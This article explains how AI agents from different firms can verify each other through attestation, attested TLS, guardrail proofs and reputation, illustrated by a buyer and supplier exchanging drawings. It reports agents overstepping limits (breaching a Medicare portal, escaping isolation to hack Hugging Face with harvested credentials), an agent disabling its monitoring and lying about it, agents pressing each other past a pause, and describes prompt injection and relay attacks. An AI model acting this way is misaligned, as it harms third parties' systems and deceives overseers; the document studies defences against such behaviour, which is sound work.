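# Mutual attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and reputation as ways for AI agents of different organisations to trust one another

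## The problem of relying on an agent that another organisation controls

Mutual attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and reputation systems are three ways for one AI agent to check another that it does not control. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that plans and acts for a person or organisation, using tools and messages. An attestation is a signed statement of what software a computer is running, backed by that computer's hardware. Attestation is mutual when each agent checks the other before either discloses anything or acts. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. A reputation system collects reports of past conduct and turns them into a signal for future partners.

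All three techniques are older than today's AI agents. They matter for these agents because companies now let them deal with other companies' agents, often with no person watching, and the other company can change its agent's model, instructions or tools without notice.

### A buyer and a supplier with no history

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a research centre funded by the British state agency ARIA, illustrates the problem with a purchase in *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*. A manufacturer's agent is looking for a new supplier of a component, and a supplier's agent answers with claims about the supplier's production process, carbon footprint and finances. The manufacturer's agent cannot check these claims because the records behind them are confidential, and the supplier cannot tell whether the buyer is serious. Human auditors address this problem today,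 but too slowly and expensively for agents that negotiate at scale. CCTI hypothesises that cryptographic proofs would let agents reach agreements that they would otherwise miss.

In another version of the purchase, the buyer has secrets too. A manufacturer needs a machined housing for a new pump. Its purchasing agent finds the agent of a supplier it has never met. Before sending any drawings, it receives assurances that the supplier's parts will meet the specification, that the supplier's agent will keep the drawings confidential, and that this agent runs a safety filter. A safety filter, or guardrail, is software that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls against safety rules. The buyer now has four things to find out.

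- Who is this? The agent may or may not act for the firm whose name it gives.
- What is it running? The answer covers the model, its instructions and the filter.
- Did it follow a given rule? One such rule is that every housing in the last batch was within tolerance.
- How will it behave next, once it has the drawings?

The supplier is the prover, the party that provides evidence about itself or its data. The buyer's agent is the verifier, which checks the evidence and decides whether to rely on it. The roles reverse when the supplier wants evidence about the buyer. Compliance means satisfying a stated rule that someone can check. An agent may comply with every rule on a list and still be unsafe in ways the list omits.

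Some of the supplier's assurances are much easier to check than others. Whether the filter is on is a fact about software. The buyer can eventually use a gauge to check whether a housing meets the specification. Confidentiality is the hardest to check because it is a promise about the future, and a breach would happen on a machine the buyer never sees, perhaps months later, with nothing to alert anyone.

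### Hashes, signatures, certificates and commitments

Most of the machinery for answering these questions rests on four cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and a file that differs by one comma gives a hash that looks unrelated. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly recover an unknown file from its hash or find two files with the same hash. A manufacturer that has kept only the hash of revision 7 of a drawing can therefore check whether a file it receives is revision 7, but it can't use the hash to judge whether the drawing is any good.

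A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer holds two related numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. The signer's computer calculates the signature from the private key and the hash of the message. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can then check the signature. If somebody changes the unit price from 41.70 to 47.10 dollars after the signing, the check fails. A passing check shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true or that the holder obtained the key legitimately.

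A public key is only a number, so the buyer also needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a short document, signed by a certificate authority, that pairs a public key with a name, such as a web domain. The buyer's software comes with a list of authorities whose keys it accepts, and web browsers check a bank's site in the same way. The authority has usually verified only that the applicant controls the domain, and has not checked how the applicant treats other people's drawings.

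The last tool, a commitment, fixes a secret number without revealing it. Suppose the supplier wants to fix its production cost x now and disclose it later. It picks a long random number r, computes c = H(r, x), where H is a hash function, and sends c to the buyer. To disclose the cost, it reveals r and x, and the buyer checks that their hash equals c. The supplier cannot switch to another cost, because it would need a second input with the same hash. Without the random number, the buyer could learn x early by hashing every plausible cost until one matched c. Some zero-knowledge proofs can show that a committed number has a certain property, such as lying within a stated range, without revealing the number.

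### What the agents' protocols carry

Two open protocols carry much of the communication between agents and the outside world. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, and its latest version is dated 28 July 2026 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Google and partners launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it, according to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*. The purchasing agent would use MCP to look up stock levels in the manufacturer's own database, and A2A to talk to the supplier's agent.

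An A2A conversation starts from an agent card, a small file that an agent's operator publishes about it. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* requires a name, a description, the interfaces through which others can reach the agent, a version and a set of skills. The fuller format in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* also allows the card to be digitally signed, and it defines skills as "largely a descriptive concept", meaning behaviours the agent is likely to perform successfully. A supplier could write "keeps customer drawings confidential" in the description and sign the card, but the signature would show only who wrote the claim, not whether it is true.

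An early version of the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets the goal that agents should work together without access to each other's internal state. This suits firms with trade secrets, but it means the buyer cannot see inside the agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, finds that A2A's signatures protect the integrity of an agent's card, while the protocol leaves identity and authorisation decisions to others. It also notes that MCP puts identity out of scope by design, although MCP has added support for OAuth 2.1, a standard way of granting a program limited access.

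### What an authenticated identity settles

The buyer's agent can fetch the supplier's card and check its signature, open an encrypted connection, check the certificate, and have the other side sign a nonce, a random number used only once, to rule out a replay of an old exchange. If these checks pass, the agent is connected to a program with access to the supplier's private key. The checks don't verify which model is behind that program, so the supplier could replace the model and they would still pass.

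Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that people conflate under an agent's "identity": the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority that a person or firm has delegated to it. The most mature standards identify the running process, which, in the survey's words, "authenticates the container and not the content". Even a perfect credential for the content would not establish how the agent will behave, since the same model can give different outputs on the same input. Many organisations do not yet identify even the running process. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, which makes it hard to establish afterwards which agent did what.

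Two incidents in 2026 show that a known name or a valid credential can give little assurance about how an agent will behave. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one of them, drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. There it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

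OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Australia's own systems had not caught it. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor.

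The agent was an internal one without the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models, which bears directly on the buyer's problem. Even if the portal had been able to authenticate the agent as OpenAI's, that would not have shown which of the company's agents it was or which safeguards it had. Attestation or a proof would not necessarily have protected the portal, though, because the server had a flaw that anyone could have used. The remedy for that flaw is to repair the server.

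In the second case, AI agents passed login checks because their credentials were valid. During internal security tests in July, agents at OpenAI escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, confirmed that they worked and passed them to the others. An agent later combined this access with several software flaws to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers.

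### Why asking the other agent is not enough

The buyer's agent could simply ask the supplier's agent its questions, and for low-value dealings it probably will. The answer may be wrong even if nobody intends to deceive. A safety filter usually runs outside the model, so the model may be unable to tell whether the filter is on and can only repeat what its instructions contain. Language models also overstate what they can do. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, a comparison of how agent protocols establish trust, Hu and Rong (2025) warn that agents built on them may hallucinate competence or describe themselves inconsistently under pressure from a prompt. They add that signing the answer does not help, because a signature protects a statement in transit but does not show that it is true.

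The answer may also be a lie. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent assigned to migrate a program had removed the program's monitoring and then told the user that it had not (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies in which leading models, acting as autonomous agents, sabotaged code and assisted fraud. These cases do not show that deceit is normal, but a buyer with valuable drawings has to plan for it. The supplier's operator, who writes the agent's instructions, may also have a commercial reason to want a reassuring reply.

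An agent can also be manipulated. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so someone can hide new instructions in a message or document, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent that answered honestly may act against its answer minutes later, after reading a malicious file from a third party. The buyer is exposed too, since any reply it reads could contain such instructions. OpenAI found that during the Hugging Face incident, agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on their shared message board, with a six-minute deadline. These were research models under reduced safeguards, and a commercial purchasing agent may well be harder to manipulate, but it will also deal with strangers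 who have a motive to try.

### Credentials, proofs, stakes and the other options

Besides identity and self-description, a buyer has several kinds of assurance to choose from. Hu and Rong sort them into six.

| Hu and Rong's term | What the buyer relies on | In the purchase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential, usually from a third party | An auditor's signed certificate for the factory | Can lag behind actual behaviour |
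| Claim | The agent's own description | The agent card | Nobody has verified it |
| Proof | Evidence that the buyer can check itself | An attestation of the filter; a zero-knowledge proof about a batch | Costly, and needs a precise statement to check |
| Stake | Money that the supplier forfeits for misconduct | A deposit against leaking the drawings | Someone must detect and establish the misconduct |
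| Reputation | Reports from earlier partners | Ratings by past customers | Slow to build, and open to fake identities |
| Constraint | Limits on what an agent can do | A spending cap; a partial drawing | Makes the agent less useful |

This scheme classes both attestation and zero-knowledge proofs as proof, and gives reputation its own category. The grouping makes sense from the buyer's side, because either kind of proof lets it accept a stranger with no history. But a zero-knowledge proof rests on mathematics, while an attestation rests on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, and so on the word of the company that made the chip. Attestation therefore partly resembles a brief, since a third party vouches through a key built into its hardware.

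The categories also bear on different questions. A brief helps establish who the supplier is and what an auditor once found there, while proofs help establish what is running and whether the supplier met a given rule. The buyer can judge the agent's next move only indirectly, from its record or from a deposit that makes betrayal expensive. Hu and Rong write that proofs "guarantee integrity, not alignment", since an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy. They conclude that no single mechanism suffices, and favour requiring proofs and stakes for high-impact actions, with reputation as a supplement. They based this conclusion on a comparison of designs on paper and ran no experiments with agents.

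A prudent buyer constrains its own agent to limit the damage the supplier's agent can do, whatever that agent intends. For example, the buyer's agent can hold back critical dimensions from the drawings or place a small order first. But the buyer can't constrain what happens on the supplier's machine. Once the full drawings are there, it has to rely on whatever evidence it can get about the software that handles them.

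## How two agents attest their software to each other

The administrator of an ordinary computer can read and change everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) limits that power. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory and blocks outside access to it, even by the machine's main operating system and the hypervisor, the software that cloud companies use to run many customers' systems on one machine.

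Some TEEs protect only selected parts of an application, while others, called confidential virtual machines, protect a whole operating system and everything that runs on it. A company can therefore move an existing agent into a confidential virtual machine without rewriting it. AMD, Intel, Arm and Hygon all offer hardware support for these machines (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*). On their own, they leave exposed the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), on which large language models usually run. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) therefore pair an AMD confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own protected mode, and have the two attest to each other.

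### From loaded software to a signed report

When a TEE starts, it takes a measurement, which is a hash of the software it is loading. Systems with several layers do this in stages. In an example from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it. The bootloader then hashes the core of the operating system before starting that, and so on up to the application. No layer can alter its own measurement, because the layer beneath it has already signed or locked it.

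Jin, Duan and colleagues modified a measured program's code in ten trials, and each time the measurement did not match the expected one (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026).

A measurement alone would prove nothing, since the supplier could copy the right hash from a website. The program therefore requests an attestation report from the TEE. The TEE's firmware, its built-in low-level software, writes the measurement into the report, along with a field called the report data, whose contents the program can set. The firmware then signs the report with a private key that neither the program nor the machine's owner is supposed to be able to read. The chip maker issues a certificate for that key, which chains up to a root key that the buyer's software already holds. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the chain ends at Amazon Web Services, so the buyer relies on the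 cloud provider.

### One agent checks the other

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the attestation architecture by Birkholz and colleagues as RFC 9334. The architecture gives separate names to roles that a single party often combines.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Job | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The supplier's agent in its TEE |
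| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its signing key | The chip maker |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected measurements | A developer, auditor or registry |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence | The buyer's own software, or an outside service |
| Relying Party | Decides what to do with the result | The buyer's agent |

Suppose the buyer's agent does its own appraisal and so acts as both Verifier and Relying Party. The check then runs as follows.

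1. The buyer's agent picks a nonce and sends it to the supplier's agent.
2. The supplier's agent puts the nonce in the report data field and requests a report.
3. The TEE adds the measurement, signs the report and returns it. The supplier's agent forwards it with the certificates.
4. The buyer's agent checks the signature and follows the certificates up to the root key.
5. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the expected value.
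6. It applies its own policy, and sends the drawings, sends part of them, or ends the conversation.

This takes little time. On Amazon's hardware, Jin and colleagues needed about 98 milliseconds to produce a report and 5 to verify it.

A successful check shows that a genuine TEE loaded the software the buyer wants and signed the report after the buyer sent its nonce, provided that the hardware isolates programs as designed, its signing keys have stayed secret, and the expected value belongs to that software. Physical attacks on the chip can defeat the first two conditions. Even when all three hold, the check does not show that the software produces good results. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes attestation for AI systems that score research proposals, and stresses that it can show which model and scoring rules processed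 a proposal but not that the score was fair.

The nonce also shows only that the signature is recent. If the supplier's server started in March, a report signed today may contain a measurement from March, which won't show whether an attacker has since exploited a bug in the running program. In an IETF draft, *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols*, Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) therefore call for attestation during a connection as well as at its start. They give the example of an AI agent that must supply fresh evidence before a remote service authorises a high-privilege action. The buyer could likewise request fresh evidence before each new drawing. This helps only if the evidence covers things that can change after launch, such as configuration settings.

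A buyer without the expertise to appraise a supplier's evidence can use an outside Verifier. In what RFC 9334 calls the background-check model, the buyer forwards the evidence to the Verifier and gets back a result. In the passport model, the supplier obtains the result itself and shows it to any buyer that asks. Mihalcea and colleagues favour background checks where freshness matters most, and passports where speed matters or the Verifier may be unreachable. A background check reduces privacy, because the Verifier learns which firms are dealing with each other.

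### Who goes first

To support its quote, the supplier's agent will disclose confidential records of the production process, so the supplier also wants to know that the buyer's agent runs software that deletes them afterwards. Each side would prefer to see the other's evidence first, because evidence can reveal sensitive details, such as that a machine runs an old firmware version with a known weakness.

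If each side insisted that the other attest first, neither could start. Birkholz and colleagues conclude that one side's evidence must be safe to show a stranger. The side that goes first can limit what it reveals by sending a Verifier's result instead of the raw evidence, or by using a scheme that shows only that its machine belongs to a large set of genuine ones.

An agent can attest first without revealing confidential data. The buyer's agent can send its evidence but withhold the drawings until it has checked the supplier's agent. The supplier's agent can withhold both its evidence and its process records until it has checked the buyer's agent. If either check fails, the buyer's agent has disclosed what software it runs but nothing about the pump.

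### Why a report must belong to the connection

All these checks can pass while the drawings go to the wrong machine. Suppose an intruder has redirected the buyer's traffic to its own computer and can impersonate the supplier. When the buyer's agent sends its nonce, the intruder forwards it to the supplier's genuine agent and relays the valid report that comes back. The signature, nonce and measurement are all correct, so the buyer sends the drawings, and the intruder reads them. The intruder can then forward the drawings to the genuine agent and return its quote to the buyer, so neither firm notices anything.

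In this example the intruder could be the supplier itself. It may run the approved software in a TEE to produce reports while an ordinary server receives the drawings. If the supplier keeps the key behind its certificate outside the TEE, it would not have to steal that key.

The defence is to tie the report to the keys that encrypt the conversation. Those keys usually come from TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. In TLS 1.3, the current version, the client (here the buyer's agent) picks a secret number x and sends X = g^x, where g is a public value in a mathematical group. The server (the supplier's agent) picks a secret y and sends Y = g^y. Both sides can then compute g^(xy), from which they derive the encryption keys. An eavesdropper sees X and Y but cannot feasibly compute g^(xy) from them.

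TLSLatch, a system that Gu and colleagues built, puts the following value in the server's report data:

b = H(server role, group, Y)

Here H is a hash function. The client computes the hash in the same way, using the Y it received on its own connection. If an intruder has substituted a different key share, Y′, the hashes differ and the check fails. If the intruder passes on the genuine Y, the hashes match, but the intruder does not know y, so it can only relay messages it cannot read.

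In the mutual version, the client first sends evidence bound to X. The server checks it, then produces evidence that is bound to Y and also incorporates the client's binding. After its opening message, the client's machine sends nothing over the TLS connection until it has verified the server's evidence. Each hash includes the sender's role, client or server, so nobody can present one side's evidence as the other's.

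Mutual attestation adds little delay. Gu and colleagues connected two confidential virtual machines on Hygon hardware and exchanged one kilobyte in each direction. This took 2.19 milliseconds with ordinary TLS, 6.10 when only the server attested and 8.88 when both did. Attestation does limit how many new connections a server can accept, because each report takes over 3 milliseconds to generate. The server handled fewer than 300 newly attested connections a second, which would be ample for a purchasing agent but perhaps not for a busy public service.

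### What formal analysis found in attested TLS

Protocols that combine TLS with attestation, known as attested TLS, are hard to design securely. In 2025 and 2026, researchers modelled several of them in ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks, and found serious flaws in designs that companies were already using.

Some attacks exploit missing identity checks. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed IETF protocol, both of which send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client then learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE, and a single compromised TEE could undermine every such connection. The buyer therefore needs to check the supplier's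 name as well as its software.

Relay attacks like the intruder's remain possible even when the protocol checks identity. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyses protocols that attest during the handshake, the opening exchange that sets up TLS's keys. It tests seven ways of binding evidence to the connection, using nonces, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, and combinations of these. All seven failed when the attacker had obtained the private key the server uses to authenticate itself in the handshake.

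How much this matters depends on how an attacker would get that key. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for endorsing machines by organisation, assumes that a key inside a sound TEE leaks only through a physical attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point to other ways it could leak, such as defective software or a copied virtual machine that generates the same "random" numbers as the original. They cite a flaw that could make some AMD processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success, but they do not show that it broke any attested TLS system.

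The vulnerability entered the public CVE catalogue in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Anjuna, a confidential-computing vendor, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or attestation itself. That is a fair description, and it means designers can repair the protocol. But the buyer's drawings travel over the protocol, so a secure chip would not have protected them.

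Some repairs followed quickly. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, describes a redesign of Cocos AI, one of the affected products, that ties evidence to the individual TLS session. In September, Privasys, another developer, stopped attesting during the handshake and now attests immediately after it. That month, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues judged that Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI implementation were still vulnerable. Some of the flaws were simple programming errors. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept AMD evidence with empty or missing report data, and rated the flaw's severity 9.1.

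The IETF has set up a working group, SEAT, to standardise attested TLS. According to Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes to keep attestation in the handshake. A competing draft, *Application Layer Attestation* (2025), moves it to just after the handshake, when both sides can derive a value from the finished connection and bind evidence to it. An intruder in the middle would have two connections with different values, so evidence bound to one would not match the other. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues support the later check, partly because long connections need repeated attestation anyway. Its drawback is that TLS no longer holds back application data until the check is complete, so the application, or a layer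 around it, has to do so.

They also argue that evidence must be bound to a secret shared by the two ends. TLSLatch uses only the public value Y, and Gu and colleagues defend this with a written proof that rests on stated assumptions. The crucial assumption is that the approved software attests only to a Y generated by a TLS connection inside the TEE. A bug that let the software attest to a value supplied from outside could therefore make the relay attack possible again.

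The ProVerif results also do not cover two agents that check each other, because Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues modelled only server authentication and make no claim about other configurations.

### Where expected values come from

The buyer also needs to know which measurement to expect. If the supplier's software is open source, the buyer's engineers can read the code, compile it and compute the measurement themselves. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, because compilers insert details such as the date or a folder name.

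A supplier with proprietary software could instead let an auditor inspect it in confidence. The auditor would build the program and sign a statement of its measurement, and the buyer would rely on the auditor's competence and honesty. The supplier could also publish the measurement without an auditor, which would let the buyer tell whether the software had changed, but not whether it was any good.

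A registry does this for many agents at once. In Bodea and colleagues' system, Omega, model and agent providers register their components, and the platform validates each one before using it. *C8s* (2026) describes a related design in which a central service issues certificates to attested programs, so other programs only need to check a certificate. Anyone who compromised that service could issue false certificates and impersonate any program that relies on them. The service therefore runs in a TEE itself, and the operator checks its attestation by hand when installing it.

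Mistakes can also arise when expected values are turned into the rules that apply them. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems disclosed that policies generated by its Contrast software failed to detect some swaps of one software image for another. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues list this flaw with a severity of 9.0 to 10.0, the highest in their survey.

The buyer must keep its expected values up to date, because a hash shows that two files differ but not whether the difference matters. If the supplier installs a security patch, its agent fails the buyer's check just as it would if someone had tampered with it. The buyer can accept both the old and new values while the supplier updates its servers, but it must remove the old ones promptly. Otherwise the supplier could keep running a version with a known vulnerability and still pass. Firmware updates add to the work on AMD's SEV-SNP because they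 can also change the signing key, which depends partly on the version of the platform's software.

Agents are harder to attest because, as Mihalcea and colleagues point out, their model, tools and prompt can change without any change to the program that runs them, and usually change more often than the underlying platform. Omega addresses part of the problem with what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. It measures the stable platform once and reuses the result, so later reports cover only the parts that change. This saves computing time, but someone still has to decide whether each new version of the agent is acceptable. In mutual attestation, each firm has to do this for the other's releases.

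### Agents on different makers' chips

The two firms may well use different hardware, say Intel's TDX for the buyer and AMD's SEV-SNP for the supplier. The chips' reports have different formats, and their certificates lead to different roots. Mutual attestation can still work, because the chips don't have to be compatible with each other. The buyer's agent needs software that can appraise AMD reports, and the supplier's agent needs software that can appraise Intel reports.

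An outside Verifier can do the translation instead. Birkholz and colleagues note that evidence is often specific to a manufacturer, but that a Verifier can convert it into results in a common format and sign them. An agent then needs to trust only the Verifier directly, and can apply one policy to every partner. The agents still depend on the chip makers, though. If someone extracted signing keys from AMD chips, the buyer could no longer rely on the supplier's reports, even if the buyer's own Intel hardware was sound.

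The agents must also agree on a format before they start, and an attacker could try to interfere with that negotiation to trick two agents that both support attestation into connecting without it. Mihalcea and colleagues require protection against this kind of interference, called a downgrade attack. The buyer's simplest protection is to treat missing evidence as a failed check.

A chip maker's certificate shows that a chip is genuine but not who has physical control of it. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that an owner can add an endorsement covering only its own machines. *TEE Anchor* extends this idea across different makers' TEEs, so that an organisation can vouch for hardware it keeps physically secure. An endorsement from the supplier would do little to reassure this buyer, since the supplier is the party the buyer is trying to check. The buyer would have more reason to accept one from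 an independent cloud company that hosts the supplier's agent in its own data centre.

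## What attestation can cover: the model, the prompt and the safety filter

Even when a report passes every check, the launch measurement may leave out much of what determines an agent's behaviour, because that material enters the TEE after launch or not at all.

### Six parts of an agent

| Part | In the purchase | Does the launch measurement cover it? | What else can cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
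| Weights, the numbers a model learned in training | The model that reads the drawings | Only if they are packaged with the software; large models usually load later | A hash that measured code takes while loading them |
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions | "Never quote below cost plus 12%" | Only if it is packaged with the software | A hash, which reveals a change but not the content |
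| Tools | A stock database; a program that estimates milling time | The code that calls a tool, but not a tool on another server | The tool's own attestation; limits on the calls the agent may make |
| Guardrail | A filter that stops drawings from leaving | Yes, if the measured software includes the filter and any model it uses | A report on each reply that passed through it |
| Memory | Notes on earlier customers | No, because it grows after launch | A log that exposes changes and deletions |
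| Incoming messages | The buyer's questions and drawings | No | A hash of each message in the report on the reply |

Most of the remedies in the last column work in two steps. First, the hardware measures a program whose code the buyer can inspect. That program then hashes whatever it loads or receives and puts the hashes in the report data. The buyer can rely on the hashes only if the program computes them correctly and nothing it loads later can take control of it.

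Nor would the hash of a secret prompt show whether the prompt tells the agent to pass drawings to a sister company.

### A public guardrail around a private agent

Jin and colleagues use the two-step method to deal with developers who advertise a guardrail but skip or weaken it. They put the guardrail inside a public wrapper program. An AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's TEE, loads and measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's agent without measuring it. The wrapper includes a relay that is the agent's only configured route to a language model. The relay intercepts inputs, tool calls and outputs and applies the guardrail to them.

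When the agent answers a request x with a response r, the wrapper puts this value in the report data:

d = H(x, r)

The user makes the usual checks on the report and recomputes d. If everything matches, this response came through this guardrail, and the developer has not had to reveal the agent's prompt or code. In a version for the messaging service Telegram, the report data leave out x, so the report does not show which question the response answered.

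Jin and colleagues ran their experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and exchange messages on its owner's behalf. They tried it with two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which picks out factual claims and checks them by web search. Besides altering the guardrail's code, they changed a random byte of the report in 100 trials and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. These tests covered the hashes and signatures, but not attempts to break into the enclave or fool the guardrail.

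Running in the enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. In the Llama Guard test, the average response took 2.83 seconds instead of 2.05, and the safety check took 0.55 seconds instead of 0.42.

The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent, or 18.5 times as much. This is mainly because an enclave has to hold its whole runtime in memory and so needs a larger machine than the very small one that can otherwise run OpenClaw. A manufacturer would pay about 138 dollars a month instead of 7.50, which is little compared with the value of a new pump design.

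The guardrail's accuracy is a more serious problem. On a set of real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and only 59% of the messages it flagged were in fact unsafe. A response that the guardrail wrongly passed would still carry a valid proof.

Because the guardrail has to be open source, a malicious developer can test attacks on a private copy until harmful output gets through. The unmeasured agent might also exploit a bug in the wrapper to run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to material that cannot execute, such as prompts, although that would exclude a supplier whose agent contains its own code. They warn that nobody should yet treat their system's output as "proof of safety".

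The pump buyer would also need a different guardrail, since a filter for toxic content would not detect a leaked drawing. Jin and colleagues do not try to hide the conversation from the developer, who usually carries messages between the user and the agent. The supplier could therefore copy the drawings before they reached the guardrail. To prevent this, the buyer would need an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

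### Models behind another company's interface

In these experiments, both the agent's model and the safety classifier ran outside the enclave. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through an API, and the guardrail reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting models. The measured code specifies which service to call and how. It can also require a particular certificate to show that it reached the genuine service. But the measurement does not cover what the service does with the request.

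The attested guardrail therefore relied on verdicts from an unattested computation. If the host had replaced Llama Guard with a cheaper model, the enclave's report would have looked the same.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money behind such an interface. It could use a smaller model, store the weights at lower precision, shorten the model's hidden reasoning, change the hidden prompt, or return a stored answer to a similar question. Customers cannot detect these changes from the text alone if the provider makes them only occasionally.

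An outside model also weakens confidentiality. When the supplier's agent sends a drawing to the model, the drawing leaves the enclave and the model's provider can read it. Even a buyer that has carefully checked the supplier's software may therefore expose its design to a company it never considered.

The provider could run the model in its own TEE. The supplier's measured code would then check the provider's report before sending anything, and the buyer could inspect the code to confirm this. Song objects that customers would still depend on the chip maker, and that the provider would need GPUs with a confidential mode, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Song instead proposes a cryptographic proof that the promised model produced the output. The supplier could also use a model whose weights it can obtain, and run it on attested hardware itself.

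### Measuring the whole stack

Omega, by Bodea and colleagues, takes the last of these options. Once the processor and the GPU have attested to each other and a user submits a task, Omega hashes the agent's code, the model, any add-on weights that customise it, the rules the agent must obey, the task and the result. It then combines these hashes with the user's nonce in one report.

Omega measures almost everything, whereas Jin and colleagues leave the agent private and unmeasured. Omega gives the buyer a much fuller account, but the buyer needs an expected value for every measured component, including the supplier's own code.

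Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. These results can be reused, while attesting each task's input and output takes about 0.2 seconds. Omega keeps the agent's memory in an encrypted log and marks each entry with a rising counter value. Without the counter, the agent would not notice if the machine's owner restored last week's memory, which lacks the agent's later note that the buyer forbids copying.

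Omega also restricts what the agent can do. A policy lists the servers, functions and arguments the agent may use, and how many times it may call each function. Software outside the agent's reach checks every message to a tool or another agent against this policy. Bodea and colleagues tested these restrictions with five kinds of prompt injection, in which planted text contained instructions, for example, to email secret keys to a stranger or to buy a second guitar. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without the policy and never with it, although stopping one kind required asking the user to confirm each money transfer.

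The policy blocked harmful actions but did not fully restore the agent's usefulness. The best of three models made the right tool call in 99% of ordinary tasks. Planted text reduced this to 71%, and the policy raised it only to 81%.

For the pump buyer, a measured policy is more useful than a general safety filter because it can specify exactly where the drawings may go. But it restricts only the agent's own calls. The policy must let the agent send drawings to the factory's milling software so that the factory can make the part. Those drawings then leave the attested system, and the supplier's staff can copy them.

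The published tests also used an incomplete prototype of Omega. It lacked the hardware barriers meant to separate agents sharing a virtual machine, and the experiments did not measure the platform's software as it started. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barriers would add at most 0.03% to task times, but they did not test whether the barriers would keep the agents separate.

### What confidential GPUs cost

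Running a large model inside a TEE is practical only if the GPU stays fast. In confidential mode, the GPU and the processor encrypt everything they send each other, and GPUs working together may also encrypt the traffic between them. The resulting slowdown depends heavily on the software.

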